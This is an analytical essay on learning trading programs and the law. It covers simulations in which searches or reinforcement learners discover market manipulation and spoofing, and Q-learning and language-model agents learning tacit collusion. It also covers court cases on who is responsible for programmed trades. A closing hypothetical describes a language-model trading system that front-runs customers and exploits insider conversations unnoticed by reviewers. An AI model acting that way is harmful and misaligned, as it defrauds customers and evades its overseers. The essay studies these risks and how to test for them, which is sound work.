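When staff rewrite a rule, they are the ones adapting, as when the firm saw the higher fees on its broker's statement and switched its program off. This is still true if a learning system helps them. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Jonathan Hall said he understood that firms were using deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, to look for new trading signals. By his account, they then put the signals into conventional,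 more predictable programs. The learning happens in the research department, and the program that sends the orders is still a fixed rule.

### Keeping the rules that win

Suppose a firm divides its money equally between two fixed rules. The trend rule buys after a rise and sells after a fall, and the reversal rule does the opposite. While price moves tend to continue, the trend rule gains 4% a month and the reversal rule loses 4%. If the firm leaves each rule with whatever it has made or lost, the trend rule controls 72% of the money after one year and 95% after three. If price moves began to reverse, money would shift back toward the reversal rule. The firm's trading therefore responds to the market, although neither rule has changed and nobody has decided to move money between them.

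Hall describes the same process across whole markets, where capital moves towards whoever performs best and traders who do worse run out of it. Early in his career he competed to trade first on new economic data. He says no sensible person now expects to make steady money that way against machines.

Selection of this kind can favour only rules that somebody has already tried. If fees rose until both rules lost money, the best response would be to stop trading, but this firm has no rule for that. Selection also rewards luck. Among 1,000 rules that each have an even chance of making a profit in any year, about one will profit ten years in a row, and it will be no better than the others.

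### A search that arrived at manipulation

A genetic algorithm makes up for the shortage of candidates by creating new ones from the survivors. In an early experiment of this kind, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020), Takanobu Mizuta, of a Tokyo asset management company, asked whether a program could arrive at market manipulation that its builder did not intend. Market manipulation means artificially pushing a price up or down to profit from the change, and many countries prohibit it.

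He simulated a market in one stock with 900 ordinary traders. Each trader's forecast combined three things: a return to the stock's fundamental value, a continuation of the recent trend, and random noise. Mizuta then added a trader that could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing at each of 800 moments. A strategy for this trader was a list of 800 actions, and the search for the best list worked like this:

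1. Draw 10,000 lists at random.
2. Run each list in the simulated market and record its profit.
3. Keep the 400 most profitable lists unchanged.
4. Replace most of the others with combinations of two lists from the top 400, then redraw each action in them with probability 20%.
5. Repeat for 1,500 generations.

This took 15 million runs of the market, a tiny number compared with the 3^800 possible lists, which is more than 10^381.

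The winning list bought many shares early, and the price rose. It then bought much less, but the price kept rising because the trend-following traders expected it to. The list sold its shares at these higher prices. Mizuta calls this market manipulation, which nobody had written into the program.

He also ran the search with prices that the added trader's orders could not move, which is how firms usually test a strategy on past data (backtesting). The best list then mostly bought shares when they were priced below their fundamental value, and it did not manipulate the price.

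A manipulator can exploit the trading program from the earlier examples because orders move the price. Suppose the price starts at 100 and each order moves it by 1. The manipulator buys one share at 101. The rise triggers the program to buy at 102, 103 and 104, and the manipulator then sells at 103 for a profit of 2. If the manipulator's purchase had not moved the price, the program would not have started buying.

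Mizuta's market contained many traders like that program. The weight on trends in a trader's forecast could be as high as 100, while the weights on fundamental value and noise could not exceed 1. A manipulator needs someone to buy at the inflated price, and this market had hundreds of such buyers. The simulated prices shared some statistical features with real ones, but that does not show that real traders are as easy to exploit. Mizuta ran the whole search only once. He argued correctly that one success is enough to show that a result is possible, but a single run does not show how often it would happen.

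The list itself is a poor candidate for agency because it senses nothing and would carry out the same 800 actions even if the price collapsed halfway through. The search is a better candidate because its output depended on what the orders could achieve. It produced manipulation when orders moved the price and bargain-hunting when they did not. The adaptation test checks for this kind of change. By contrast, a robot in *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) tries to distort a small simulated market by following its programmers' rule to buy 10 shares and sell them later. It would still buy 10 shares if buying no longer raised the price.

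### A market with two informed traders

Mizuta's search ended before its result could be used for trading. Programs that use reinforcement learning can keep adjusting their rules as they trade, and several may do so in the same market. The most detailed study of this situation is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), which examines whether such programs would learn to hold back from competing with one another.

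Their simulated market trades a new asset in every period, such as an option that is about to expire. The asset's value v averages 1 and varies from period to period. Four kinds of participant trade it:

- two speculators, who receive the value before they trade;
- noise traders, who buy or sell at random, as people do when they need cash;
- investors who ignore news about the value and simply buy more when the price is below 1 and less when it is above;
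- a market maker, who sees only the total order from the speculators and noise traders, sets the price, and tries to avoid both pricing errors and a large holding of the asset.

A speculator who orders x units at price p makes a profit of (v − p)x. Large orders move the price towards v, which reduces the profit on every unit.

In the main version, many investors ignore the news, and each unit ordered raises the price by about 0.002. The table shows what happens when v is 2 and the noise traders do not trade.

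| What the speculators do | A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each does its best given the other's order | 166.7 | 166.7 | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A breaks ranks while B holds back | 187.5 | 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

Both do better when they both hold back, but each can gain by being the only one to stop. Holding back also makes the price less accurate, moving it from 1.67 to 1.50 when the true value is 2.

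Suppose that v is 2 in every period and that a profit one period later counts for 95% as much. A gains 7.8 immediately by abandoning restraint. If both speculators then compete for one period, A makes 6.9 less than under restraint. The discounted loss is 6.6, so abandoning restraint still pays. If they compete for two periods, the discounted loss is 12.9 and it no longer pays. The threat of a short return to competition can therefore keep both speculators restrained, provided that each can tell when the other has abandoned restraint.

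### How the speculators learned

Dou and colleagues replaced the two speculators with programs that use Q-learning, the method by which the simulated bird learned to pull a lever. Each program takes as input the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, then chooses among 15 order sizes. With 10 possible values and 31 possible prices, its table has 10 × 10 × 31 × 15 = 46,500 estimates. After each trade, it moves one estimate 1% of the way towards the latest result. It orders at random at first and gradually relies more on its estimates.

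The programs don't send each other messages, and neither has any information about who else is trading. Each program's reward is its own profit. The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market, and a session ended only when the programs' strategies had stayed the same for a million consecutive periods.

To measure the outcome, they compared the average profit π with the profit under competition, π_N, and the profit of a perfect cartel, π_M:

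Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the version with little noise trading, the score averaged about 0.75. A perfect cartel in this market makes only 12.5% more than competing speculators, so the programs' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Each program made about 54 per period, and the investors who ignored the news lost the combined 108.

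With a thousand times as much noise, each program again made about 54. The investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

The first paper describes the scores as U-shaped, high when there was little or a lot of noise and lower in between, but always above the competitive level. Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, instead reports no collusion at the noise levels in between. The two papers agree about the results at low and high noise, and the programs' behavior differs greatly between those two conditions.

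### Restraint backed by punishment

In the market with little noise, the programs had learned to compete harder after a suspicious price. The experimenters showed this by interfering with trained programs in three ways.

When one of the two programs was forced to place a larger order than usual for a single period, it gained and the other lost. In the next period, both traded aggressively and made less than usual.

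They also added an unexpected order from the noise traders, which pushed the price against the programs. When this order was about 0.25% of a program's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, both programs traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount in all three cases. This is how a trigger works, since a trigger depends on whether the price has crossed a threshold, not on how far. The reaction was much weaker one period later.

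Finally, they trained programs without access to the previous price. These programs could not detect when another had stopped cooperating, and Δ fell to zero.

Nobody programmed the threat. Dou and colleagues explain how it develops:

1. While both programs order at random, large orders earn more than small ones, so their estimates rise.
2. As the random choices become rarer, both programs place large orders, the price moves close to the asset's value, and profits fall. The estimates for large orders fall too.
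3. Occasional random choices show that small orders do better in periods that follow a moderate price move. When both programs place small orders, the next price move is moderate as well, so the pattern repeats itself.
4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so both programs return to them.

The last step works as a punishment, although neither program represents it as one. Each program picks the order with the highest estimate for the current situation.

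### Restraint caused by a learning bias

When noise traders dominate the market, a program can infer very little from the previous price about what the other speculator did. The experimenters again forced one program to place a larger order, and it gained at the other's expense. This time the other program did not react, and the first returned to its usual order in the next period. The programs' high profits did not depend on a threat of retaliation.

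Dou and colleagues trace this to the way the programs learn from bad luck. Suppose a small order always earns 5, while a large one earns either 26 or −14 with equal chances, for a better average of 6. Suppose also that a program starts with the correct estimate of 6 for large orders and, to keep the arithmetic short, moves it halfway towards each new result. One bad result lowers the estimate to −4, and the program switches to small orders. The estimate then stays at −4 unless the program happens to try a large order again. If the first result is good instead, the estimate rises to 16 and the program keeps placing large orders, so a bad result next would lower the estimate to 1. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, because the program stops placing the orders that would correct them.

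The programs in the experiment adjusted their estimates in much smaller steps, but the noise was large enough to have the same effect. Noise affects large orders more, so both programs gave them up too readily. Each would have earned more by placing larger orders while the other kept its orders small. Because both made the same mistake, both earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the punishment route "artificial intelligence".

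### Which route is evidence of a goal?

We cannot answer this from profits alone, because the programs made about 54 per period by either route. How each program behaves when circumstances change is better evidence.

Restraint backed by punishment is good evidence that each program pursues its own long-term profit. Each program gives up an immediate gain, and numerical tests found no small change in strategy that would have served it better. When the experimenters raised the weight the programs gave to the next period's profit from 0.05 to 0.95, the programs in the quiet market colluded more, as one would expect if they held back for the sake of later profits. In the noisy market, the same change made almost no difference.

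By contrast, a program whose restraint comes from a learning bias is failing at its goal. It avoids its most profitable orders because of a few unlucky results, and it profits only because the other program fails too. It would be wrong to infer from the high profits that these programs are clever cooperators. They still have a goal in the weaker sense that their training works to raise a reward, but their collusion doesn't result from pursuing that goal well.

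Butlin's account of agency requires learning that is sensitive to how actions change what comes next, so it generally excludes programs that choose among slot machines. Dou and colleagues say that Q-learning behaves much like such a program in the noisy market. The learning algorithm is the same in both markets, but in the noisy one it has almost nothing to learn about the later effects of its orders. Oddly, Butlin's account may therefore count the same algorithm as an agent in one market but not in the other.

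Neither route shows that the two programs form a single agent with the goal of joint profit. They behave like wary rivals. In the quiet market, both programs competed harder after a random order from the noise traders, even though neither had stopped cooperating and competing harder reduced both their profits. One owner trading through both accounts would have had no reason to do this.

The timing of the adaptation also matters. The programs adapted during their long training, and their strategies had already settled when the strange price appeared, so they were only reacting to it, as a thermostat does. A frozen copy of either program would keep punishing and holding back even if this were no longer profitable.

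### Programs that plan

The programs in these experiments only update estimates from past results. Goldstein also describes a second project, with the same colleagues, on programs that can anticipate future events. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026) presents this ability as the core technology behind agentic AI systems, which pursue long-term objectives by working out the consequences of their present actions.

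In this simulation, the asset's value rose and the planning programs bought together, which pushed the price up further than the news justified. They then sold gradually, and the price returned to the asset's value. Their profit came from momentum traders, who buy because the price has been rising. Programs that could not plan did not do this.

The outcome is almost the same as Mizuta's, which is striking because the methods are quite different. But both markets contain momentum traders, who follow trends, so the two results are not independent evidence that manipulation would be profitable in a real market. The natural next experiment would be to remove the momentum traders. If the programs then stopped inflating the price, this would show that they had been doing it for profit.

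### How far do these results reach?

Some of the criticism is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, counts 322 uses of its variants in Dou and colleagues' paper and asks how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour: traders collude if they make more than they would under competition and each could temporarily gain at the others' expense by deviating. Brown is right that this is not the everyday meaning, and whether it should be a legal one is a separate question. The findings would be the same under another name. The objection is most persuasive for the noisy market, where "shared mistake" would be a more accurate term.

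A more serious objection is that the programs need an enormous amount of training. It took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which at one trade a second, day and night, would last between about eight months and 1,600 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains why Q-learning is so slow to collude. A program has to estimate the value of every action in every situation, and it cannot learn to collude while its rival is still choosing at random, because a rival that ignores its actions cannot punish them.

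One reply is that markets are fast. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (2022) points out that securities traders can interact millions of times in a short time, unlike shops that change their prices once a day. At a thousand trades a second, the shortest training in the experiments would take less than six hours, but the longest would take more than a year and a half. The market would also have to stay the same throughout the training.

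Dou and colleagues reply that firms do not train such programs in live markets. Hedge funds often train them in simulated markets first, as makers of driverless cars do with simulated roads. This answers the objection about time, but in the experiments the two programs learned together, and each settled into a strategy that suited the other's. Two competing funds would train their programs separately, each against its own simulated rivals. A program that had learned to hold back in its own firm's simulator might not meet a rival that had learned the same signals.

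Critics also suspect that the results depend on the settings, and research on programs that set prices for goods gives this some support. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of that research, reports that profits in one model fell as the programs chose from more finely spaced prices. In another, a newer method based on a neural network learned to collude faster but ended with lower profits. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) cites a study in which neural networks sped up learning, but collusion disappeared in large groups of up to ten firms.

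Dou and colleagues varied many of their settings and report that collusion persists across a wide range of learning speeds and rates of random choice, and when the market maker also uses Q-learning. Giving the programs a longer memory strengthened collusion through punishment. Adding speculators weakened collusion, consistent with the research on prices. They also warn that limiting the programs' memory, an obvious remedy for punishment strategies, could worsen the learning bias.

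These replies cover variations on one method in one kind of market. Dou and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and leave more advanced learning methods and realistic market data to later work. The study's investors also lose money in every period of the quiet market without changing how they trade, which real investors might not tolerate for long. The July 2025 version had not passed peer review, and Dou and colleagues list the paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

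Goldstein argues that experiments on programs avoid a problem with experiments on people, who may act differently in a laboratory. The programs have no information about whether a market is real. This is a good point about the programs, but it does not make the simulated market more like a real one.

### Agents built on language models

A trader built on a language model, by contrast, has already learned from a great deal of writing about competition, prices and cartels before a run begins. It can also respond to what happens during the run, even though its weights stay fixed.

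*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measures how much this matters in a market where the agents set prices for goods instead of trading securities. Two language-model agents, both set up to be patient, repeatedly chose prices and reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average. The Q-learning traders needed at least 20 million periods to settle. The markets and the definitions of success differ, so these figures don't give an exact ratio, but the objection about long training is much weaker against language models.

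The experimenters then paired a language-model agent, based on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a Q-learning agent. Both agents weighted the next round's profit at 95% of the current round's, and the Q-learning agent observed both prices from the previous round. Sustained collusion did not emerge. Each condition had only ten runs of at most 1,000 rounds, so collusion might have appeared later. The result still supports the doubt that programs will collude when different firms train them separately.

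A language-model agent's goal is harder to identify than that of a Q-learning trader, which has a reward the experimenter can read and change. The language-model agent has a goal in its instructions, plus any habits it picked up in training, and either could explain 195 rounds of high prices. An experimenter could test which by changing the market so that high prices were no longer profitable. An agent pursuing profit should then lower its prices, while one repeating a pattern from its training might not.

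Language models also raise a problem separate from collusion. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents with the same underlying model, or with similar training data, may make the same errors at the same time. Gode and Sunder's random traders made an efficient market partly because their bad prices were unrelated to one another. Suppose 100 traders each estimate a price with a typical error of 10. If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by 1. If every pair of traders' errors has a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically wrong by about 5.5, and adding more traders barely reduces the error. A market that works well with random traders might therefore work badly with many copies of the same intelligent trader.

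### The Bank of England's warning

Hall raised both concerns in May 2024, using two imaginary programs. One of them, "Val", compares prices with what assets are really worth. It makes markets more efficient in normal times, but if every firm ends up with much the same Val, they will all be wrong at the same time when conditions suddenly change. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, which attracted many imitators in the 1990s and almost collapsed in 1998.

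"Flo" predicts what other traders will do. Hall thought that such a program might learn to collude, citing an earlier version of the experiments by Dou and colleagues. He also thought it might learn that unstable markets are profitable and so act to make a shock worse. This behavior could remain hidden on ordinary days, when the program would have no occasion for it.

He stressed that he was describing a possible future, not what he saw in markets at the time. Firms had their own reasons to be cautious. He cited a Dutch survey of trading firms that found machine learning in wide use, but mostly in simple statistical forms rather than neural networks.

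Since then, the evidence from simulations has become stronger. The planning programs that inflate a price and then sell are close to what Hall feared from Flo, and results from the language-model agents suggest that collusion may not need long training. Learning programs also seem to be entering real markets. Dou and colleagues mention that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading.

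Researchers still lack evidence about what these programs do in real markets. Goldstein wrote in 2026 that they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. High profits would not show what the programs are doing, because they could come from punishment, a shared learning bias or better information. Hall's warning has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

Hall suggested that firms test such programs against other learning programs before using them, and search for any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. Following the experiments described here, a tester could give the program a chance to profit from making a price fall worse, then remove the profit and leave everything else the same. If the program amplified the fall only when it could profit, it would be steering the market for gain. If it amplified the fall in both cases, it might still be dangerous, but because it followed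 a rule that ignores its own effects, as the selling program of May 2010 did.

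## Whose act is a trade made by a program?

Even if testing showed that a trading program had deepened a price fall for profit, a court would still have to decide who was responsible, and much of the law depends on what somebody knew or intended. When a program trades unattended, nobody knows about or intends that particular trade. If the program is only a designed mechanism, the court would naturally look instead at what its designer or user knew or intended. But if it is an agent that found its own way to make money, nobody may have had the relevant knowledge or intent.

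With simple machines, it is easy to say who made the contract. In a 1971 case about a car park's ticket machine, the English judge Lord Denning held that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. The machine does not need a mind, because its owner fixed the terms in advance. In 2007 another English court reasoned similarly about software that sold insurance policies before the insurer's staff knew about them. The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), drew on both decisions in a harder case, where two programs had traded at a price that no person would have accepted.

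### Ether at 250 times its price

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore for digital currencies such as bitcoin (BTC) and ether (ETH). It also ran a program that did about 98% of the market-making (keeping offers to buy and sell constantly available) there. The program took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, used the exchange through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

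B2C2's software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on each side of the order book. It needed a starting price to run, so Boonen programmed it to fall back on selling ether at 10 BTC each when the book was nearly empty. The market price was about 0.04 BTC.

The trouble developed over six days in April 2017:

1. Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its market-making program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders.
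2. Other people's trades gradually used up the orders that were already waiting.
3. The exchange's software checked the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. With so few orders left, it calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software had too few orders to work from, so it was offering ether at the fallback price. The purchases for the two customers went through at that price.

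In 13 trades, B2C2 gave up about 309 ETH, worth roughly 12 BTC at the usual rate, and received about 3,093 BTC. One of the customers had owned only about 13.5 BTC. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because filled orders were irreversible under the exchange's terms.

Quoine's main defence was that the customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, provided that side behaved unconscionably. The programs had all done what their code specified, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

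### The programmer or a reasonable trader?

Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended, because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned before the trades happened, so a programmer who discovered the fault and left the software running to profit from it would have had the relevant knowledge.

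The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep the software working and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen had not thought in detail about how somebody might come to pay it. The majority said he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events", so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not the terms of the trades.

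Jonathan Mance, who dissented, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen had already answered this at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". His firm was connected to 15 exchanges, so he could quickly check that nothing in the wider market explained the price. Mance would have let Quoine reverse the trades, since nobody had suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

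The majority's approach holds traders to the system they chose. They had agreed to let programs trade without a final human check and had not negotiated a right to review the results. The approach can favour programmers who give the least thought to unlikely events, though courts can limit this by asking what a programmer ought to have known. Mance's test avoids that problem and works well when a price is 250 times too high. It would be harder to apply to a price 50% too high, because reasonable traders might disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

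Both opinions treat the software as a mechanism with a derived purpose and look for knowledge in real or hypothetical people. They differ on what should happen when a mechanism operates in circumstances its maker never considered.

### A program built to cancel its orders

Criminal cases usually require proof of more than knowledge. To convict a trader of spoofing, the offence Sarao admitted, US prosecutors must prove that the trader intended to cancel the orders. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) noted that Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under the anti-spoofing provision. His appeal led to the first guidance on the provision from a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

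Coscia commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks in 2011. One round of copper trading shows how they worked. The prices are in the exchange's units, where the smallest possible change is 5.

1. The program placed a small order to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price.
2. It placed large orders to buy at 32,740, then 32,745, then 32,750. Demand appeared to be rising, and somebody bought the five contracts at 32,755.
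3. The program then reversed the pattern, with a small order to buy five contracts at 32,750 and large orders to sell 184 contracts at slightly higher prices. Supply now appeared plentiful, and the small order went through.
4. It cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained one price step on each of the five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times and made him $1.4 million.

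Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have accepted them while they were open. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so cancelling proves little. The prosecution had to show what he intended when he placed his orders.

The design of the programs was part of the evidence. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a very short time, usually milliseconds, when the small order had gone through, or when somebody began to accept a large one. The last condition is especially revealing because a trader who wants to sell 184 contracts is normally pleased when the first few sell, but this program withdrew the rest.

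The trading record matched the design:

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

Other traders mostly placed orders of one size and cancelled them at one rate. About 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 0.57% of Coscia's. The Seventh Circuit held that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that a jury could reasonably infer intent from all of it together. The court upheld his conviction and three-year prison sentence.

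The record resembles the evidence in a behaviour test, because it shows what the programs did. The cancellation conditions also show what the programs would have done in other situations, which is closer to the adaptation test. But the court used both kinds of evidence to learn about Coscia's goals, not the programs'. When investigators asked why only the large orders had these conditions, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed," but this did not help him because he had commissioned the programming.

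### What if nobody chose the strategy?

The Singapore majority treated two descriptions of a deterministic program as equivalent: it gives the same output for the same input, and it does only what somebody programmed it to do. A learned policy that is frozen after training can fit the first description but not the second, because no person chose its responses. Conversely, Gode and Sunder's random traders are not deterministic, but they follow a one-line rule that anyone can understand. For deciding whose knowledge counts, whether a person chose the rule matters more than whether the program is predictable.

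The trial judge in Singapore compared simple programs to a kitchen blender, which does what its user makes it do. But he expected the law to develop when a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Experiments have produced a learned version of Coscia's strategy. Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated market and trained a recogniser to detect its pattern of orders. He then replaced the spoofing program with one that learned by reinforcement to maximise profit, and it discovered spoofing by itself as the most profitable strategy available.

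Suppose a firm used such a program in a real market. Its orders might look much like Coscia's, but the designer could truthfully testify to having instructed it only to make money. The code might contain no readable conditions for cancelling orders, only numbers set by training. An investigator could retrain a copy in a simulated market where other traders ignored large orders. If the copy stopped placing them, this would be good evidence that the original used them to mislead other traders. But the statute applies to a "person" who intends to cancel, and the experiment would not identify a person with that intent.

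Mizuta cites the legal writer Scopino for the view that US rules may not hold the builder responsible in such a case. In August 2025, in a case against three former JPMorgan traders, the Seventh Circuit held that spoofing counts as fraud, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel reports in *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. But fraud also requires intent, so the ruling does not remove the difficulty.

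The Singapore majority's timing rule suggests a partial solution. A firm may not know on the first day that its program has learned to spoof, but after a month it will have records of thousands of cancelled orders. If someone there understands the pattern and leaves the program running, the firm's position becomes much more like Coscia's. Refusing to look may not protect the firm, because the majority treated shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. The rule doesn't cover the period before anyone suspects anything, when a program that trades thousands of times a second can do a lot of harm.

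Mance's test carries over more easily, because it does not depend on how the program came to place an order. A price of 10 BTC would be just as obviously wrong if a neural network had chosen it. But the test is for deciding whether to undo a trade, not whether to punish anybody, because what a hypothetical reasonable trader would have thought does not show that the real defendant had intent.

A better question may be whether the firm took enough care. Byrd found that his program could avoid spoofing and still make a profit, though a smaller one. Now that such results are public, a firm that trains a program only to maximise profit, and never checks for manipulation, can less easily claim that it could not have foreseen the outcome. Mizuta suggests training a program only on past data, where its orders cannot move prices, so that it cannot learn to manipulate the market. But then it also cannot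 learn to limit its price impact for legitimate reasons, such as selling a large holding without causing a crash. The remedy would also stop working if the program kept learning after it began trading.

### From companies to machines

When a program built by careful people does harm, there may be nobody to blame. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies have already raised the same problem. In 1987 a passenger ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held nobody responsible to the degree that the harm seemed to require. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List proposes holding the company itself responsible, in addition to any individuals who were at fault.

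For this to make sense, a company has to be an agent. List's conditions are that it has:

- states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs;
- states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

List argues that some organisations meet the conditions for agency, because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as having goals. If we need a property to explain something, we have a provisional reason to believe the property is real. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because describing it as an agent explains nothing further. A computer system can meet the same conditions with electronic parts, and List describes companies as artificial intelligence that uses people in place of those parts.

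Responsibility requires more than being an agent, since a dog has goals and we do not put it on trial. List argues that a responsible agent must also be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to do so, and control what it chooses. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees to make such judgements. List accepts that existing AI systems might not meet these requirements, but sees no reason in principle why a machine never could.

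List recognizes that a machine is not responsible just because blaming it would fill a gap in responsibility, any more than a hurricane would be. He therefore places the burden on those who want to use the machines. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings, such as finance and medicine, only if the system is itself fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility. Assets or insurance would guarantee compensation. Where a responsible machine is unrealistic, List suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if nobody was careless.

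### What a company has that a program lacks

The comparison with companies is weakest on how an organisation responds to moral reasons. If a regulator tells a company that its sales methods are unfair, people in the company hear the argument, and some may feel ashamed or fear for their jobs. The company can respond because these people can, but a trading program has no such members. List replies to this objection that only the response of the whole organisation matters, however its parts produce it, so a machine might achieve the same result in another way.

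This is a fair reply to the claim that machines could never be responsible, but it does not show how to build a responsible one. Byrd's program usefully learned to avoid a pattern of orders that a recogniser could detect, but this does not mean it understood that misleading other traders is wrong. If the recogniser missed some variant of spoofing, the program would have no reason of its own to avoid it.

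Language models come closer, because they can discuss whether a trade would be fair. A tester would need to find out whether arguments about fairness affect what the model does, and could do so by giving it a sound objection to a profitable trade, then an equally confident but irrelevant one. A model that dropped the trade only after the sound objection would show some of the responsiveness List requires. A model that dropped the trade after both objections, or agreed with the sound one and traded anyway, would not.

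It is also difficult to punish a program. A fine on a company reduces what its owners have, so they press the managers to change. A fine on a program would come out of money its owner had set aside, so the owner would pay. If the law treated the program as a separate person, the owner could put $1 million in its account, let it cause $50 million of harm, and avoid paying the remaining $49 million. List wants to stop people from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it", and his financial guarantees would prevent this if they were large enough. But with guarantees that large, holding the program responsible adds little. For the trading programs described so far, strict liability for the firm seems the better choice.

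### A program that trades ahead of its customers

Imagine that in 2028 a financial firm adapts an openly available language model to trade. Three earlier attempts, each given $1 million for computing and $1 million to trade with, have failed. The firm tells the new system to use only the money it is given but does not limit its access to the market. It also lets the system read much of the firm's internal data in real time.

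The system makes a moderate profit. Some of its best strategies would be illegal for a person. One is front-running, which means buying just before the firm's own customers do. If a customer's large order is about to push a share from $100 to $101, the system can buy 1,000 shares at $100, sell them at $101 and make $1,000, while the customer pays more. The system also analyses private conversations about companies whose shares the firm's staff may not trade because they have inside information. Employees occasionally review the trades, but they don't notice these strategies because they can't follow the system's reasoning and aren't looking for misconduct.

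This case is arguably closer to a badly specified goal than to autonomy. The firm instructed the system to make a profit without making the legal limits clear, and the system followed that instruction. On this view, autonomy is a matter of degree, and this system has little of it compared with one that chooses its own goals.

This is right about the system's ultimate goal, which came from the firm. But a system can have both a badly specified goal and autonomy. The fund's selling program of May 2010 had a poor instruction, and it had almost no autonomy because its designers had fixed how it would respond. The trading system of 2028 also has a poor instruction, but nobody told it to front-run customers. It found this strategy in the firm's data and used it because it was profitable. The system therefore has a good deal of autonomy in its methods and very little in its ultimate aim. Autonomy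 does come in degrees, but a single scale hides this difference.

The distinction also matters for blame. A criminal conviction under US securities law requires wilful conduct, so it seems unlikely here, because nobody at the firm intended the illegal trades. The reviewers suspected nothing, so they do not seem to have deliberately ignored the obvious either. But the firm gave a profit-seeking system access to its customers' orders and hardly checked how it used them, which is strong evidence of negligence. The firm can be responsible for this even if the system counts as an agent, just as an employer can be at fault for giving a new trader the same access without supervision.

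The firm could also test how much of the problem lay in the instruction by telling the system not to trade ahead of customers and changing nothing else. If the system stopped, a clearer instruction would have prevented most of the harm. If it instead began to buy options on the same shares just before customers' orders arrived, rewording the instruction would not be enough, and the firm would have to cut off the system's access to the orders.
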